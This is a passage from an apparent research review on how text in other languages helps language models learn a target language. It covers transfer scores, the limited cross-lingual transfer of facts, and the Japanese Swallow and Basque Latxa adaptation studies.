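If the other language makes no difference, the bilingual model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the target language, and scores 0. If it needs only 70 billion, it scores (84 − 70)/42, or +0.33. It has then trained on 35 billion target-language tokens instead of 42 billion, so the 35 billion foreign tokens replaced 7 billion target-language ones. A score of +1 would mean foreign text was as useful as target-language text. A negative score means the other language hindered learning.

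The researchers measured the score directly for pairs among ten widely used languages. To estimate it for the other pairs, they took a model already trained on 420 languages, trained it further on one language at a time, and recorded how its loss changed in the others. The estimates matched the measured scores well (R² of 0.85), but this comparison covered only the ten widely used languages, so the estimates for small languages are less certain.

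English was among the five best helpers for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison, French for 16, Spanish for 13 and Hebrew for 11. Close relatives also did well. Swedish and German helped Norwegian most, Indonesian helped Malay, and Hebrew helped Arabic. Longpre and Ebrahimi think English, French and Spanish help so widely because their web text is good, varied and plentiful. Quantity can't explain much of the score, since each language in a pair supplies half the tokens, but it matters a great deal in practice because far more text is available in English.

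On average, though, the scores were negative, at −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not. Read literally, a score of −0.39 means the bilingual model needs about 50 billion target-language tokens, plus 50 billion foreign ones, to match a monolingual model trained on 42 billion. The scores were probably negative because a small model has to use the same parameters for both languages. Urdu and Pashto interfered with every other language, according to the estimates.

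These averages understate how much foreign text can help a small language. The comparison is with a monolingual model trained on 42 billion tokens, and Catalan, Basque and many other languages have much less text than that. Scores were higher when the models had trained on fewer tokens. They also rose with model size, and languages in badly matched pairs interfered with each other much less in the larger models. All the models in the study were small by current standards, so the biggest developers should see less interference than these scores suggest.

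Help was often one-sided. Across all pairs, how much language A helped B was almost uncorrelated with how much B helped A (−0.11). French and Spanish helped each other about equally, as did Russian and Ukrainian, but the help was unequal between Chinese and Farsi and between Russian and Vietnamese. English also lost the most efficiency from multilingual training, which the researchers take as a sign that English gains less from other languages than they gain from it.

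Cao and colleagues also found that script matters, using a different method. They trained two Chinese-focused models of 684 million parameters on the same amount of text. Half of each model's text was Chinese, and nearly all the rest was Spanish for one model and Japanese for the other. The model trained with Japanese had a much lower loss on Chinese text, which the researchers attributed to the many words and characters that Japanese and Chinese share. Language family alone could not explain this result, because neither Japanese nor Spanish is related to Chinese.

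### Who gains from transfer

If transfer depends on shared script and vocabulary, languages that resemble English, such as Norwegian and Dutch, should gain the most from the huge supply of English text. Thai, Hebrew and Persian should gain less. The Malay and Hebrew results of Cheng and colleagues fit this pattern.

Languages other than English can help too. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, gave three commercial models (GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3) short comprehension questions in 12 languages. None did best in English, which came sixth for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3. Closeness to Spanish predicted accuracy much better than closeness to English did, and GPT-4o was slightly better in languages further from English. It answered 92% of the Catalan questions correctly, compared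 with 82% in English and 59% in Japanese. There is so little Catalan text on the web that GPT-4o's Catalan probably benefits a lot from training on Spanish and other related languages. The number of speakers mattered much more for languages with non-Latin scripts than for those with Latin ones, which could mean that text in related languages can make up for a shortage of text in a Latin-alphabet language.

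The effective-data law also implies that additional local text helps less when a model has already learned from foreign text. Suppose a national archive adds 10 billion tokens in the target language, and the exponent is 0.4, close to those for English and Hindi. If the model already has 10 billion tokens of effective data, the archive cuts the penalty from limited text by 24%. If foreign text has already raised the effective data to 100 billion tokens, the same archive cuts the penalty by only 4%. Norway's results follow the same pattern, with the extended dataset helping the from-scratch model far more than the one built on Mistral 7B.

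Transfer makes a small nation's model better but its data less of an advantage. A Norwegian team that downloads an English-trained model already has most of what it needs to build a good Norwegian one, and so does a team in California. For a language very different from English, foreign text is a poorer substitute, so local text is worth more to whoever holds it. Training on smaller languages seems to do little for English and the other big languages, in which developers already have the most text. This weakens the idea that national text could lift a model's general ability to the frontier.

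### Whether a lower loss means a better model

All of this evidence from ATLAS concerns test loss, but users care about what a model can do. To check whether the two are linked, Cao and colleagues took models of 1.46 billion parameters and compared each model's loss in a language with its accuracy on three tests in that language. The tests involved choosing a sensible ending for a passage or a story and working out what a pronoun refers to. Lower loss went with higher accuracy, with correlations above 0.90 in magnitude for the tests overall. The link was weakest in Japanese, where loss explained about two-thirds of the variation in accuracy.

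That supports using loss as a rough guide to language understanding, but these tests are easy and require no mathematics, code or knowledge of a particular country. Loss is an average over all the words in a text, and most words are predictable from grammar and common usage. A model can therefore lower its loss in Arabic by learning general patterns of text from English, even if it cannot recall in Arabic any fact it read in English.

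### Shared concepts, separate facts

A model passes text through a stack of layers, each made up of many small units called neurons. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes an account, proposed by several research groups, in which the early layers turn words from any language into shared concepts, the middle layers work on those concepts, and the last layers turn the result into words of the output language. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) found that in models trained on Finnish and English, close to 60% of the neurons in two of the middle layers were largely unaffected by which of the two languages the text was in. The proportion hardly depended on how much parallel text (the same content in both languages) the models had trained on, so developers do not seem to need translations to get this sharing. The sharing is only partial,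 since earlier research summarized in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) found some components that serve all languages and others that are specific to one.

This kind of sharing may explain why foreign text lowers the loss, but facts transfer between languages much less easily. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, tested this by inventing 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They wrote documents about each fact in English and Arabic and mixed them into the training text of new models, so that each fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. They then asked the models multiple-choice questions in both languages and calculated how much each appearance of a fact had raised accuracy. Their score is the gain from an appearance in the other language as a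 percentage of the gain from an appearance in the question's language. It would be 100% if facts passed freely between languages.

For a 360-million-parameter model, the score was 0.9%, so the model would need to read a fact about 110 times in English to gain as much in Arabic as from reading it once in Arabic. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the score was 5.9%, or about 17 readings. Scores were little higher for English and Russian than for English and Arabic. Although almost none of the facts transferred between languages, the bilingual models had a slightly lower loss on English text than models trained on the English half alone.

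To find the cause, the researchers trained models on two copies of English that were identical except that each had its own set of tokens, as if every word had a different code number in each copy. Facts learned in one copy did not carry over to the other, even at seven billion parameters. When the researchers forced each pair of matching tokens to share half of their internal representation, the score rose to 83%. They then replaced each word of Arabic text with an English word, keeping the Arabic order and grammar, and the score for English and Arabic rose from 0.9% to 12.6%. Spelling the Arabic words in Latin letters did not help at all. The languages need to share tokens with the same meaning, which related languages do through shared names and similar words. This is probably a large part of why script predicts transfer so well in ATLAS. But even after the rewriting, about seven-eighths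 of the value of a fact did not carry over to the other language, so tokens can't be the whole explanation.

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), Oji, Braun and colleagues ran a similar test with real facts and a method closer to the one most national teams use. They continued training a 572-million-parameter English model on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text. In one version, they first removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of 500 test facts, so that the model could know about those subjects only from English. Each question had five possible answers, with plausible wrong ones.

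Of the facts this model got right in English, it got 39.9% right in Persian. That is well above the 26% the original model scored before any Persian training, but a model trained on the complete Persian text got 59.7%. Removing a similar number of sentences at random made no difference, so the drop came from the missing facts, not from having less text.

The gap was widest for facts about Iran and the Persian-speaking world. The typical subject of such a fact appeared 284 times in the English training text, compared with 196,000 times for subjects known worldwide. The model initially knew only about a fifth of the Persian-related facts in English, and it got a quarter of those right in Persian, which is no better than its starting score. That quarter is only 6 facts out of 24, so the figure is imprecise. Across all facts, where the result is more reliable, transfer improved steadily as subjects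 appeared more often in English. National text therefore has an advantage on local facts that English text cannot easily make up. This advantage need not be limited to a country's own developers, because the Persian text in the experiment came from FineWeb-2, which any developer can download.

The models in both experiments were small, but the barrier also appears in much bigger ones. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) tested five models of 30 billion to 235 billion parameters on questions about local facts from around the world. They asked the questions in the language where the fact was likely to appear and in others. After controlling for how hard the questions were and how well each model understood each language, they found that a model was 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to answer correctly if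 the question was in the same script as the fact's original language. Once script was taken into account, sharing a language or a language family made no significant difference.

Some of the facts a model seems to lack are stored in it, but it fails to retrieve them. *PolyFact* (2026) reviews studies suggesting that models often fail to connect a question to the shared concepts, or to put the right concept into the right words, even when they hold the knowledge. Cheng and colleagues also cite research showing that models often store the same fact twice, once per language. When Bandarkar and colleagues gave three of their models the key name from the question in its original spelling, accuracy rose by 2.1 points on questions that crossed scripts and by 0.5 points on the others. They also trained two models on a few hundred examples of working out which name a foreign spelling might stand for,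 and both improved modestly. Neither method added new facts, so a foreign developer could use both without obtaining more national text.

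## Which abilities depend on local-language text

The transfer experiments mostly tracked one measure at a time, such as loss or recall of invented facts, in models trained for the purpose. In *Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (2024), Saito, Mizuki and colleagues instead tested 35 existing public models on 19 benchmarks, ten in Japanese and nine in English. They looked for skills that came with English text and those that came only with Japanese.

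Eleven of the 35 models had trained mainly on English and four on many languages. Five were Japanese models trained from scratch on 130 billion to 1,050 billion tokens of Japanese. The other 15 were English models given continued pretraining on 18 billion to 175 billion tokens of Japanese. All were base models, so differences in instruction tuning could not affect the results.

### English scores predict most Japanese scores

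Saito and colleagues tested several skills in both English and Japanese. For academic subjects, they used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and a Japanese translation of it. Across the 35 models, the correlation between English and Japanese scores was 0.91 for academic subjects, 0.94 for school arithmetic and 0.98 for coding, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Models that wrote good programs from English instructions also wrote good programs from Japanese ones, whichever language they were mostly trained on.

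Three tests did not fit the pattern. Two are knowledge tests with questions based on Japanese Wikipedia, some about Japan's history, geography and notable people. The third is translating news from English into Japanese. Translation scores had almost no correlation with scores on the English tests. Scores on NIILC, one of the knowledge tests, correlated negatively with most English tests, so models that did better on those English tests tended to do slightly worse on NIILC.

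### Finding the abilities behind the scores

The researchers used principal component analysis (PCA) to find out how many separate abilities lay behind the 19 scores. Suppose there were only two tests, arithmetic in English and arithmetic in Japanese, and each model were plotted on a graph with one score on each axis. With a correlation of 0.94, the points would lie close to a straight line. A model's position along that line would contain nearly all the information in the two scores, so one number could replace both.

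PCA does the same with 19 tests. It first puts all the scores on a common scale, by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its spread. It then looks for a weighted sum of the 19 scores,

component = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₉z₁₉,

where z₁ is a model's rescaled score on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. The first component uses the weights that make the sum differ as much as possible between models. The second uses the weights that do this best while staying uncorrelated with the first, and so on. If a few components account for most of the differences between models, the tests measure only a few abilities.

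Four components accounted for 90.8% of the differences. Saito and colleagues call the first (65.2%) general ability because nearly every test in both languages counts towards it about equally. The second (15.4%) is the Japanese factor. The third (7.0%) covers arithmetic and coding in both languages, and the fourth (3.2%) has no clear meaning.

The researchers repeated the analysis on the 20 models trained from scratch and found much the same factors. Sixteen of the 19 tests had weights between 0.22 and 0.28 in the general factor. The other three, two on knowledge about Japan and one on translation into Japanese, had weights close to zero in the general factor and 0.48 to 0.54 in the Japanese factor. Translation out of Japanese had similar weights in both (0.23 and 0.25), which makes sense if a model needs Japanese text to write good Japanese but can read it largely with skills learned from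 other text.

### What each factor follows

The researchers then compared the factors with the compute used to train on each language's tokens. Continued pretraining separates this compute well from total compute. Llama 2 70B trained on about 2 trillion tokens, of which the researchers assume 2 billion were Japanese. A Tokyo team trained it further to make Swallow 70B, bringing the Japanese tokens to about 102 billion. This raised Japanese compute about 50-fold but total compute by only 5%.

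The table shows how closely each factor followed the logarithm of compute.

| Factor | English compute | Japanese compute | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 0.916 | weak (no figure given) | 0.938 |
| Japanese knowledge and translation into Japanese | 0.164 | 0.779 | 0.186 |

Judging by the squares of these correlations, English compute accounts for about 84% of the differences in general ability and 3% of those in the Japanese factor. Japanese compute accounts for about 61% of the differences in the Japanese factor. Saito and colleagues conclude that Japanese developers have good reason to add Japanese text to improve a model's knowledge of Japan and translation into Japanese, but little reason to add it to improve mathematics, coding or academic knowledge.

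### How far the Japanese study can be trusted

This study is observational, so teams that used more Japanese text may also have differed in skill, filtering or choice of starting model.

The low correlation between English compute and the Japanese factor is also weaker evidence than it looks. PCA forces the second component to be uncorrelated with the first, and the first correlates so closely with English compute that the second's correlation with it could be at most about 0.40. The raw scores are better evidence, because the weak link between English tests and translation into Japanese appears there without any PCA. The researchers also found a separate Japanese factor using a method that lets factors correlate with each other, though the first factor then looked more like skill in English than general ability.

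Total compute predicts general ability slightly better than English compute does (0.938 versus 0.916), but with only 27 models, the difference could easily be chance. English made up roughly 40% to 95% of the training text in the models with known or estimated shares, so the study cannot show whether general ability depends on English text in particular or whether text in any language would work as well. If any language would work, Japanese text can also build general ability, but only by adding more tokens to train on. Few countries could supply enough text in their own languages to matter, given how far even Spanish and French trail English in web text.

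Many of the token counts are estimates. Where developers had not published a figure, Saito and colleagues assumed, for instance, that Japanese made up 0.1% of the training text for Llama models and half of it for Japanese models trained from scratch. These guesses could be off by a factor of two or more. But the models' Japanese compute varies about a thousandfold, so such errors would weaken the 0.779 correlation rather than create it.

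The tests probably make general skills look more independent of language than they are. The Japanese tests of academic subjects, arithmetic and coding are translations from English. In the coding test, only the problem description is in Japanese, and the answer is a program. A Japanese university entrance exam, which the researchers list as future work, would mix general skill with local content.

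Models can also be less skilled in one language than another even when their scores in the two are highly correlated. If Japanese text raised every Japanese model's academic score by five points, the English and Japanese scores would still rise together. In *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025), a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 1,000 mathematics problems in English still scored about 27 percentage points lower in other languages than in English. Adding translations of the same problems cut the gap to about 23 points. This gain did not require a country's own text, because the added problems were translated from English.

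Earlier findings also conflict with part of the conclusion. Saito and colleagues reviewed 15 reports on models for other languages. Local text improved commonsense reasoning in eight and made no difference in one. It improved performance on academic subjects in five and made no difference in two. The reports covered only 2.5 types of task on average, and none tested coding. Still, among the smaller models in the Japanese study itself, those with continued pretraining tended to beat English models on the Japanese tests, except in arithmetic and coding.

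Some of the researchers also build Japanese models, and seven of the 35 models belong to their own Swallow family. They have an interest in finding that Japanese text helps, so that finding is harder to believe than their finding that it does nothing for mathematics or coding. They have published all the scores, so others can check both findings.

The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest fell behind the frontier long ago. The general factor still appears in newer models, at least on standard tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the differences.

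### The same model with and without Basque text

Experiments on Basque provide the controlled comparison that the Japanese study lacks. Basque is a language of northern Spain and southwestern France with no known relatives. *BertaQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,756 trivia questions with three possible answers each, so guessing would score 33%. Half of the questions are local, such as where a champion of Basque pelota was born, and half are global, such as who wrote the James Bond music. Professional translators put the original Basque questions into English.

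In English, GPT-4 Turbo got 91.7% of the global questions right but only 72.2% of the local ones. Latxa is a version of Meta's Llama 2 that continued pretraining on Basque text, mostly news and other web pages. At 70 billion parameters, this training raised the score on local questions from 49.2% to 62.6% and lowered the score on global questions from 77.7% to 73.6%, even though all the questions were in English. At seven billion parameters, the score on global questions fell much further, by 11 points.

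When the questions were in Basque, the same 70-billion-parameter model gained 27 points on local questions and 18 on global ones. It had already known the global facts, as its English score shows, but had not understood Basque well enough to use them. Local text can therefore raise a model's score on general questions in the local language without adding general ability.

The improvement in English is surprising, because Gaber and colleagues found that facts hardly pass between languages during pretraining. The form of the questions may partly explain it. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) criticises BertaQA because its local questions tend to contain the names of Basque people and places. These names are usually spelled alike in Basque and English, so they may have helped the model find the facts. The paper also objects to the multiple-choice format, which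 lets a model pick an answer it could not have produced itself.

*BertaQA* also found a link between general and local ability. Among the models without extra Basque training, local and global scores had a correlation of 0.844, so models that were better in general tended to know more about the Basque Country. The Japanese study found no such link for knowledge of Japan, but nearly half of its models had extra Japanese training, which raises local knowledge without making a model stronger overall. Models therefore gain some local knowledge as they improve in general, and more from training on local text.

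The same Basque research centre later repeated the experiment with a better starting model. Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B further on about 3.5 billion tokens of Basque, along with English examples of instructions and responses. The Basque text equalled about 0.02% of the 15 trillion tokens that the Llama 3 models trained on. The table shows some of the scores on questions in Basque.

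| Test in Basque | Llama 3.1 70B | With Basque text | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BertaQA, local questions | 53.5 | 77.7 | 74.8 | 80.5 |
| BertaQA, global questions | 83.5 | 87.4 | 91.0 | 93.5 |
| Basque language exams | 43.6 | 68.0 | 74.3 | 81.6 |
| School arithmetic | 76.4 | 80.0 | 79.2 | 85.2 |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 68.5 | 68.9 | 76.7 | 79.6 |

As the Japanese study would predict, the gains were largest in local knowledge and command of the language. Scores on academic subjects hardly changed. But the eight-billion-parameter version gained about seven points on academic subjects and eight on arithmetic, probably because it understood Basque much worse to begin with. This may explain why earlier studies of other languages disagree, since many started from small models that were weak in the target language. The Basque training also lowered the models' scores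 in English and Spanish, so it did not make them more capable in general.

Training Llama 3.1 70B on Basque text improved its scores on some tests of reasoning in Basque but not others. In *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects* (2026), the plain model was slightly better than the Basque-trained version at judging which stories were physically plausible (84.8% against 81.5%). The Basque-trained version scored higher on two finer-grained measures of reasoning (30.5% against 26.8% on the harder one) and on every measure in a western Basque dialect.

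Sainz and colleagues also had 1,680 Basque speakers compare answers from pairs of models. The speakers rated the Basque model's language as highly as that of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, but preferred the content of GPT-4o's answers. In February 2026 a European supercomputing programme gave the project more computing time. According to the project description, EuroHPC JU's *Improving the linguistic proficiency of the public open LLM for Basque*, the model needs further work to compete with the best closed models.

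Models can also do well on math problems in a language without math training in that language. In *On-Policy Delta Distillation for Multilingual Math Reasoning* (2026), researchers trained models to imitate stronger ones at mathematics, using either several languages or English alone. Models trained only in English had competitive scores on Korean and Japanese problems, but they often answered in English. In one setting, the share of Japanese questions answered in Japanese fell from 91% to 30%.

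### The language of the question and the origin of the model

A model might do better on questions about Egypt when asked in Arabic because it stores those facts in Arabic, or because its developers trained it on more Arabic than others did. *The Masked Advantage* helps distinguish these explanations by comparing questions about local culture with questions that require no local knowledge, each asked in English and in the local language.

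Raw percentages are hard to compare across sets of questions that differ in difficulty, so the researchers used a standard formula from educational testing. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ (theta) is the model's ability on that kind of question in that language, and b is the difficulty of the question. The units are log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A log-odds of 0 means a 50% chance of a right answer, +1 means 73% and −1 means 27%. Because the formula gives a question the same difficulty in both languages, b cancels out when the researchers subtract the English ability from the local-language ability.

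On questions that need no local knowledge, English was ahead by 0.79 on average, so a question that a model gets right half the time in English would be right 31% of the time in the local language. On cultural questions, the local language was ahead on average in Chinese (+0.48) and French (+0.42), but English was level or ahead for most other languages. Models from a region were then compared with all other models on that region's language. The percentages in the table are calculated for a question that a model gets right half the time in English.

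| Language of the cultural questions | Models from the region | All other models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic (two UAE models) | +0.82 (69%) | −0.12 (47%) | +0.94 |
| Chinese (six Chinese models) | +1.07 (74%) | +0.28 (57%) | +0.79 |
| French (three French models) | +0.70 (67%) | +0.38 (59%) | +0.32 |

The +0.94 thus measures how much more the UAE models gain than other models from being asked in Arabic instead of English. It does not mean that they know more about the Arab world. A model that answers 30% of the questions correctly in English and 40% in Arabic gains more than one that answers 80% correctly in both. When the researchers removed the effect of general language proficiency, the differences were +0.60 for Arabic, +0.70 for Chinese and +0.30 for French, so most of the regional effect concerns cultural knowledge, not fluency.

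The likely cause is that these developers trained on more local text, but the researchers did not measure the training data. The Arabic result comes from two sizes of a single model, Jais 2, and there were only 139 French questions. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also answered most cultural questions better in the local language, so this advantage is not unique to national models.

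Adapting a model to one language had a less consistent effect on knowledge. All five adapted models did better than general models on cultural questions in their target language, relative to English. After the correction for language proficiency, the two Greek models and the Polish one still outperformed the general models. The Persian and Arabic models fell slightly behind, so adaptation seems to have mainly improved their language proficiency.

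The method assumes that translation leaves a question's difficulty unchanged. Native speakers checked the translations of the cultural questions, but the assumption may hold less well for some languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found that the ranking of mathematics problems by difficulty was similar across European languages but quite different in Swahili and Telugu, which is one of the 13 languages in *The Masked Advantage*.

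Simple accuracy scores also depend on both local knowledge and language proficiency, because a model that is weak in a language cannot make much use of what it learned in that language. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a competition on everyday local knowledge, GPT-4.1 answered 78.6% of the questions about France correctly in French and 67.4% in English. It did better in English on questions about Ireland (60%, against 41% in Irish) and the Basque Country (53.6%, against 46% in Basque).

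### Local knowledge in open-ended questions

*MSQA* tests cultural knowledge with 1,064 short-answer questions in 11 languages. Native speakers wrote them from local sources, and each has one checkable answer. On the 84 French questions, CroissantLLM, a French-oriented model with 1.7 billion parameters, answered 11 correctly (13.10%), while Qwen3 of the same size answered 3 (3.57%). Two equally good models would differ by this much about one time in twenty, so the result is suggestive but not strong. A European multilingual model from Mistral with three billion parameters scored 19.05%, compared with 5.95% for a Qwen model with two billion.

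Scale still mattered far more than national focus. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79.7 on the French questions, on a slightly different measure that also accounts for declined answers. A small country's model could be the best of its size on local culture and still answer only a fraction as many questions correctly as the largest foreign models.

Among large models, the effect of local text shows up as uneven scores across sets of questions. Doubao 2.0 Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, scored 55.7 on the Chinese questions, above GPT-5.5 at 44.5 and almost level with Gemini. On the Thai questions it scored 30.9, while GPT-5.5 scored 58.5. ByteDance researchers helped to build the benchmark and used an earlier test of Doubao and two other models to judge how hard the questions were, so there is reason for some caution about the exact scores. Several Chinese models had similarly uneven scores,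 as one would expect if cultural knowledge depended on how much text about a place each developer had used.

### Looking the facts up instead

Developers would have less reason to train a model on local text if it could search for local facts instead. *MSQA* tested retrieval, in which a program searches the web and gives the model the results along with the question. GPT-5.2 and a smaller Doubao model gained four to five percentage points, but DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 18.5%.

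In another comparison, models scored 21.1 when answering directly in the original language and 25.9 with web search. Translating the question into English raised the score to 25.5, and adding search to the translation brought no further gain. The researchers found direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions, so an English search could not have found most of the answers. They blame local sources that search engines index poorly and models that fail to use search results.

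Generic web search therefore does not reliably make up for missing local knowledge. But the experiment used one search system and only some of the models, leaving out Gemini, the strongest. It also searched the open web, not a national library or a newspaper archive. The researchers recommend connecting models to authoritative local sources. A country that holds such sources could run a foreign open-weight model on its own servers and have it consult them to answer questions, without training on them.

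## Adding a language to an existing model: Swallow

The Swallow models, which were among those in the Japanese study, are a well-documented example of continued pretraining. Researchers at the Tokyo Institute of Technology trained the first versions on a supercomputer run by a state research institute and released them in December 2023. *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024) compares each Swallow model with the model it started from. This is a stronger test than the one by Saito and colleagues, who compared models from many different teams.

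### Building the first Swallow

Swallow started from Llama 2, which Meta had trained mostly on English and released in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Llama 2's tokenizer used far more tokens than necessary for Japanese text. For example, it split the single character for "cat" into three tokens, one for each byte of the character's encoding and each meaningless on its own.

The team added 11,176 Japanese characters and word pieces to the vocabulary, for a total of 43,176 tokens. A model stores a list of numbers, called a vector, for each token. The team initialized each new token's vector with the average of the vectors of the old tokens that had spelled it, rather than with random values.

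They then trained the models on about 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. About 1.6 billion tokens came from Japanese Wikipedia, and the rest of the Japanese text came from the Swallow Corpus, which the team had filtered from Common Crawl. The remaining 10% was English, half web pages and half scientific papers.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, the added training took about 5.0 × 10²² operations, a small fraction of what Meta had already used. At the speed Fujii and colleagues measured on their 256 NVIDIA A100 chips, their training would take about two weeks and Meta's about eight months.

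### Gains and losses by task

The table shows scores for the smallest and largest models. The tests above the Japanese average row are in Japanese or involve translation.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Swallow 7B | Llama 2 70B | Swallow 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia questions (NIILC) | 34.1 | 59.7 | 52.6 | 69.6 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 42.4 | 50.8 | 46.6 | 62.9 |
| Common sense | 38.5 | 48.1 | 86.9 | 93.5 |
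| Reading comprehension | 79.2 | 85.7 | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| School arithmetic | 7.6 | 12.4 | 35.6 | 48.4 |
| Translation into Japanese | 17.8 | 25.1 | 26.4 | 30.4 |
| Translation into English | 17.4 | 15.1 | 24.0 | 23.0 |
| Summarisation | 19.1 | 18.3 | 23.6 | 22.7 |
| **Japanese average** | 32.0 | 39.4 | 48.3 | 55.3 |
| Trivia in English | 62.7 | 48.4 | 82.4 | 77.6 |
| School arithmetic in English | 14.1 | 11.3 | 52.8 | 48.7 |
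| **English average** | 49.0 | 44.0 | 62.7 | 60.4 |

Scores on encyclopedia questions improved most, by 17 to 26 points depending on model size. Many answers changed from wrong to right, and few from right to wrong. Translation into Japanese improved at every size, while translation into English got worse.

The Japanese text probably raised Japanese arithmetic scores by letting the model use arithmetic it had already learned in English, not by improving its general ability. After the extra training, the largest model's Japanese score had risen and its English score had fallen, so it scored almost the same on the Japanese test (48.4) as on the English test it is translated from (48.7). Basque training raised scores on global trivia in the same way.

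Fujii and colleagues also tested the models after roughly every 20 billion tokens. The average Japanese score kept rising up to 100 billion tokens, but the first 20 billion brought the largest gain and each later batch brought less. A country with only 20 billion tokens of text could get a good part of the benefit. The researchers did not publish this comparison for each task, so it is unclear whether knowledge of Japan levels off sooner or later than the average.

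Swallow also scored 8 to 17 points higher on the Japanese average than Japanese models of the same size that other teams had trained from scratch. One of them, PLaMo-13b, was trained on 180 billion Japanese tokens, twice as many as Swallow, and 1.32 trillion English tokens. It scored slightly higher than Swallow 13B on questions that combine several facts (51.9 against 50.6), but much lower on arithmetic (3.6 against 20.4) and common sense (22.7 against 78.4). Twice the Japanese text did not make PLaMo-13b better overall, but the models differed in more than their starting points, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of starting from Llama 2.

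### Changing the vocabulary and linking the languages

To find out what the new vocabulary contributed, the researchers also trained versions of Swallow without it. The expanded vocabulary made generating Japanese text up to 78% more efficient, which means the same text took about 56% as many tokens. It had little effect on the scores, although summarisation got 5% to 15% worse at every model size. Question answering changed by up to about 10% in either direction, with no consistent pattern across sizes. Fujii and colleagues suspect that the expanded vocabulary matters more in tasks with long inputs.

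With the same number of training tokens, the version with the larger vocabulary was trained on considerably more Japanese text, but it was no better at answering questions about Japan. The extra text may have helped a little, while the new tokens, which had received less training, may have cancelled out the gain. The main benefit of a larger vocabulary is that it makes a model cheaper to run.

Parallel text had a narrower and clearer effect. The team mixed in about 22 million pairs of matching Japanese and English sentences from the web. This improved translation into Japanese by 9% to 24% and translation into English by 14% to 51%, enough to make up for the loss in the table. Other skills did not improve consistently, so the sentence pairs taught translation without helping the model use its English knowledge in Japanese.

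Yamada and Ri (2024), in *LEIA*, tried to move that knowledge more directly. They used Wikipedia, whose articles link to one another and to articles on the same subject in other languages. Where a Japanese article linked to the Eiffel Tower, for example, they inserted the tower's English name beside the link, between two special markers. They left out half of the insertions at random so that the training text would still resemble ordinary Japanese. A model trained on this text could then connect the Japanese sentence with what it had learned about the Eiffel Tower in English. The experiments by Gaber and colleagues suggest this might help, since facts moved between languages far more easily when the languages shared tokens.

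The gains were real but small. Yamada and Ri first trained Llama 2 7B on up to 200 million tokens of Wikipedia in each of seven languages. On one test of common sense, the average score rose from 33.6 to 36.0, where guessing would score 25. On another it rose from 30.2 to 30.6, where guessing would score 20. They then applied the method to Swallow 7B, which had already trained on 90 billion Japanese tokens:

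| Test in Japanese | Swallow 7B | With plain Wikipedia | With English names added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense, sentence endings (X-CODAH) | 42.0 | 40.7 | 42.5 |
| Common sense, questions (X-CSQA) | 41.0 | 39.6 | 42.1 |
| Common sense (JCommonsenseQA) | 80.3 | 79.3 | 80.6 |
| Encyclopedia questions (NIILC) | 59.5 | 58.0 | 60.3 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 50.8 | 50.3 | 54.5 |
| Quiz questions (JAQKET) | 39.1 | 35.0 | 41.3 |

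More good local text does not always help. Plain Japanese Wikipedia lowered every score in the middle column. Yamada and Ri think the models adapted too closely to its uniform, formal style and then did worse on text written in other ways. The English names more than reversed the drop, and they come from public links that anyone can use.

### Forgetting what the model already knew

Continued pretraining changes the same parameters that hold a model's existing skills, so learning Japanese can overwrite some of those skills. The usual remedy for this "catastrophic forgetting" is replay, or mixing some of the original training data into the new data. Fujii and colleagues cite earlier work in which replaying 1% of the old data was enough. They did not have Llama 2's training data, so they used other English text instead.

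The Swallow team tried only two mixtures of Japanese and English, one with equal amounts of each and one with nine parts Japanese to one part English. After about 20 billion tokens, the second was slightly better on the Japanese tests, and they chose it on those scores alone. The experiment therefore does not show how much English ability a larger share of English would have preserved.

With one-tenth English in its training data, Swallow lost 5.0 points on the English average at 7 billion parameters, 4.8 at 13 billion and 2.3 at 70 billion. The loss was greatest in trivia, where the smallest model could no longer answer nearly a quarter of the questions it had previously answered. Larger models probably lose less because they have more room for both languages. Countries that can afford to adapt only small models therefore give up more general knowledge in exchange for local knowledge.

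Forgetting became a bigger problem once developers began releasing reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Naoaki Okazaki's slides on how the Swallow team builds such models, *継続事前学習による推論型大規模言語モデルの構築* (2026), report that ordinary continued pretraining made a reasoning model stop reasoning and greatly lowered its scores. The team therefore included worked solutions in the continued pretraining. When it left them until instruction tuning, the model repeated the same thoughts without reaching an answer on 10% to 40% of the problems from the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition.

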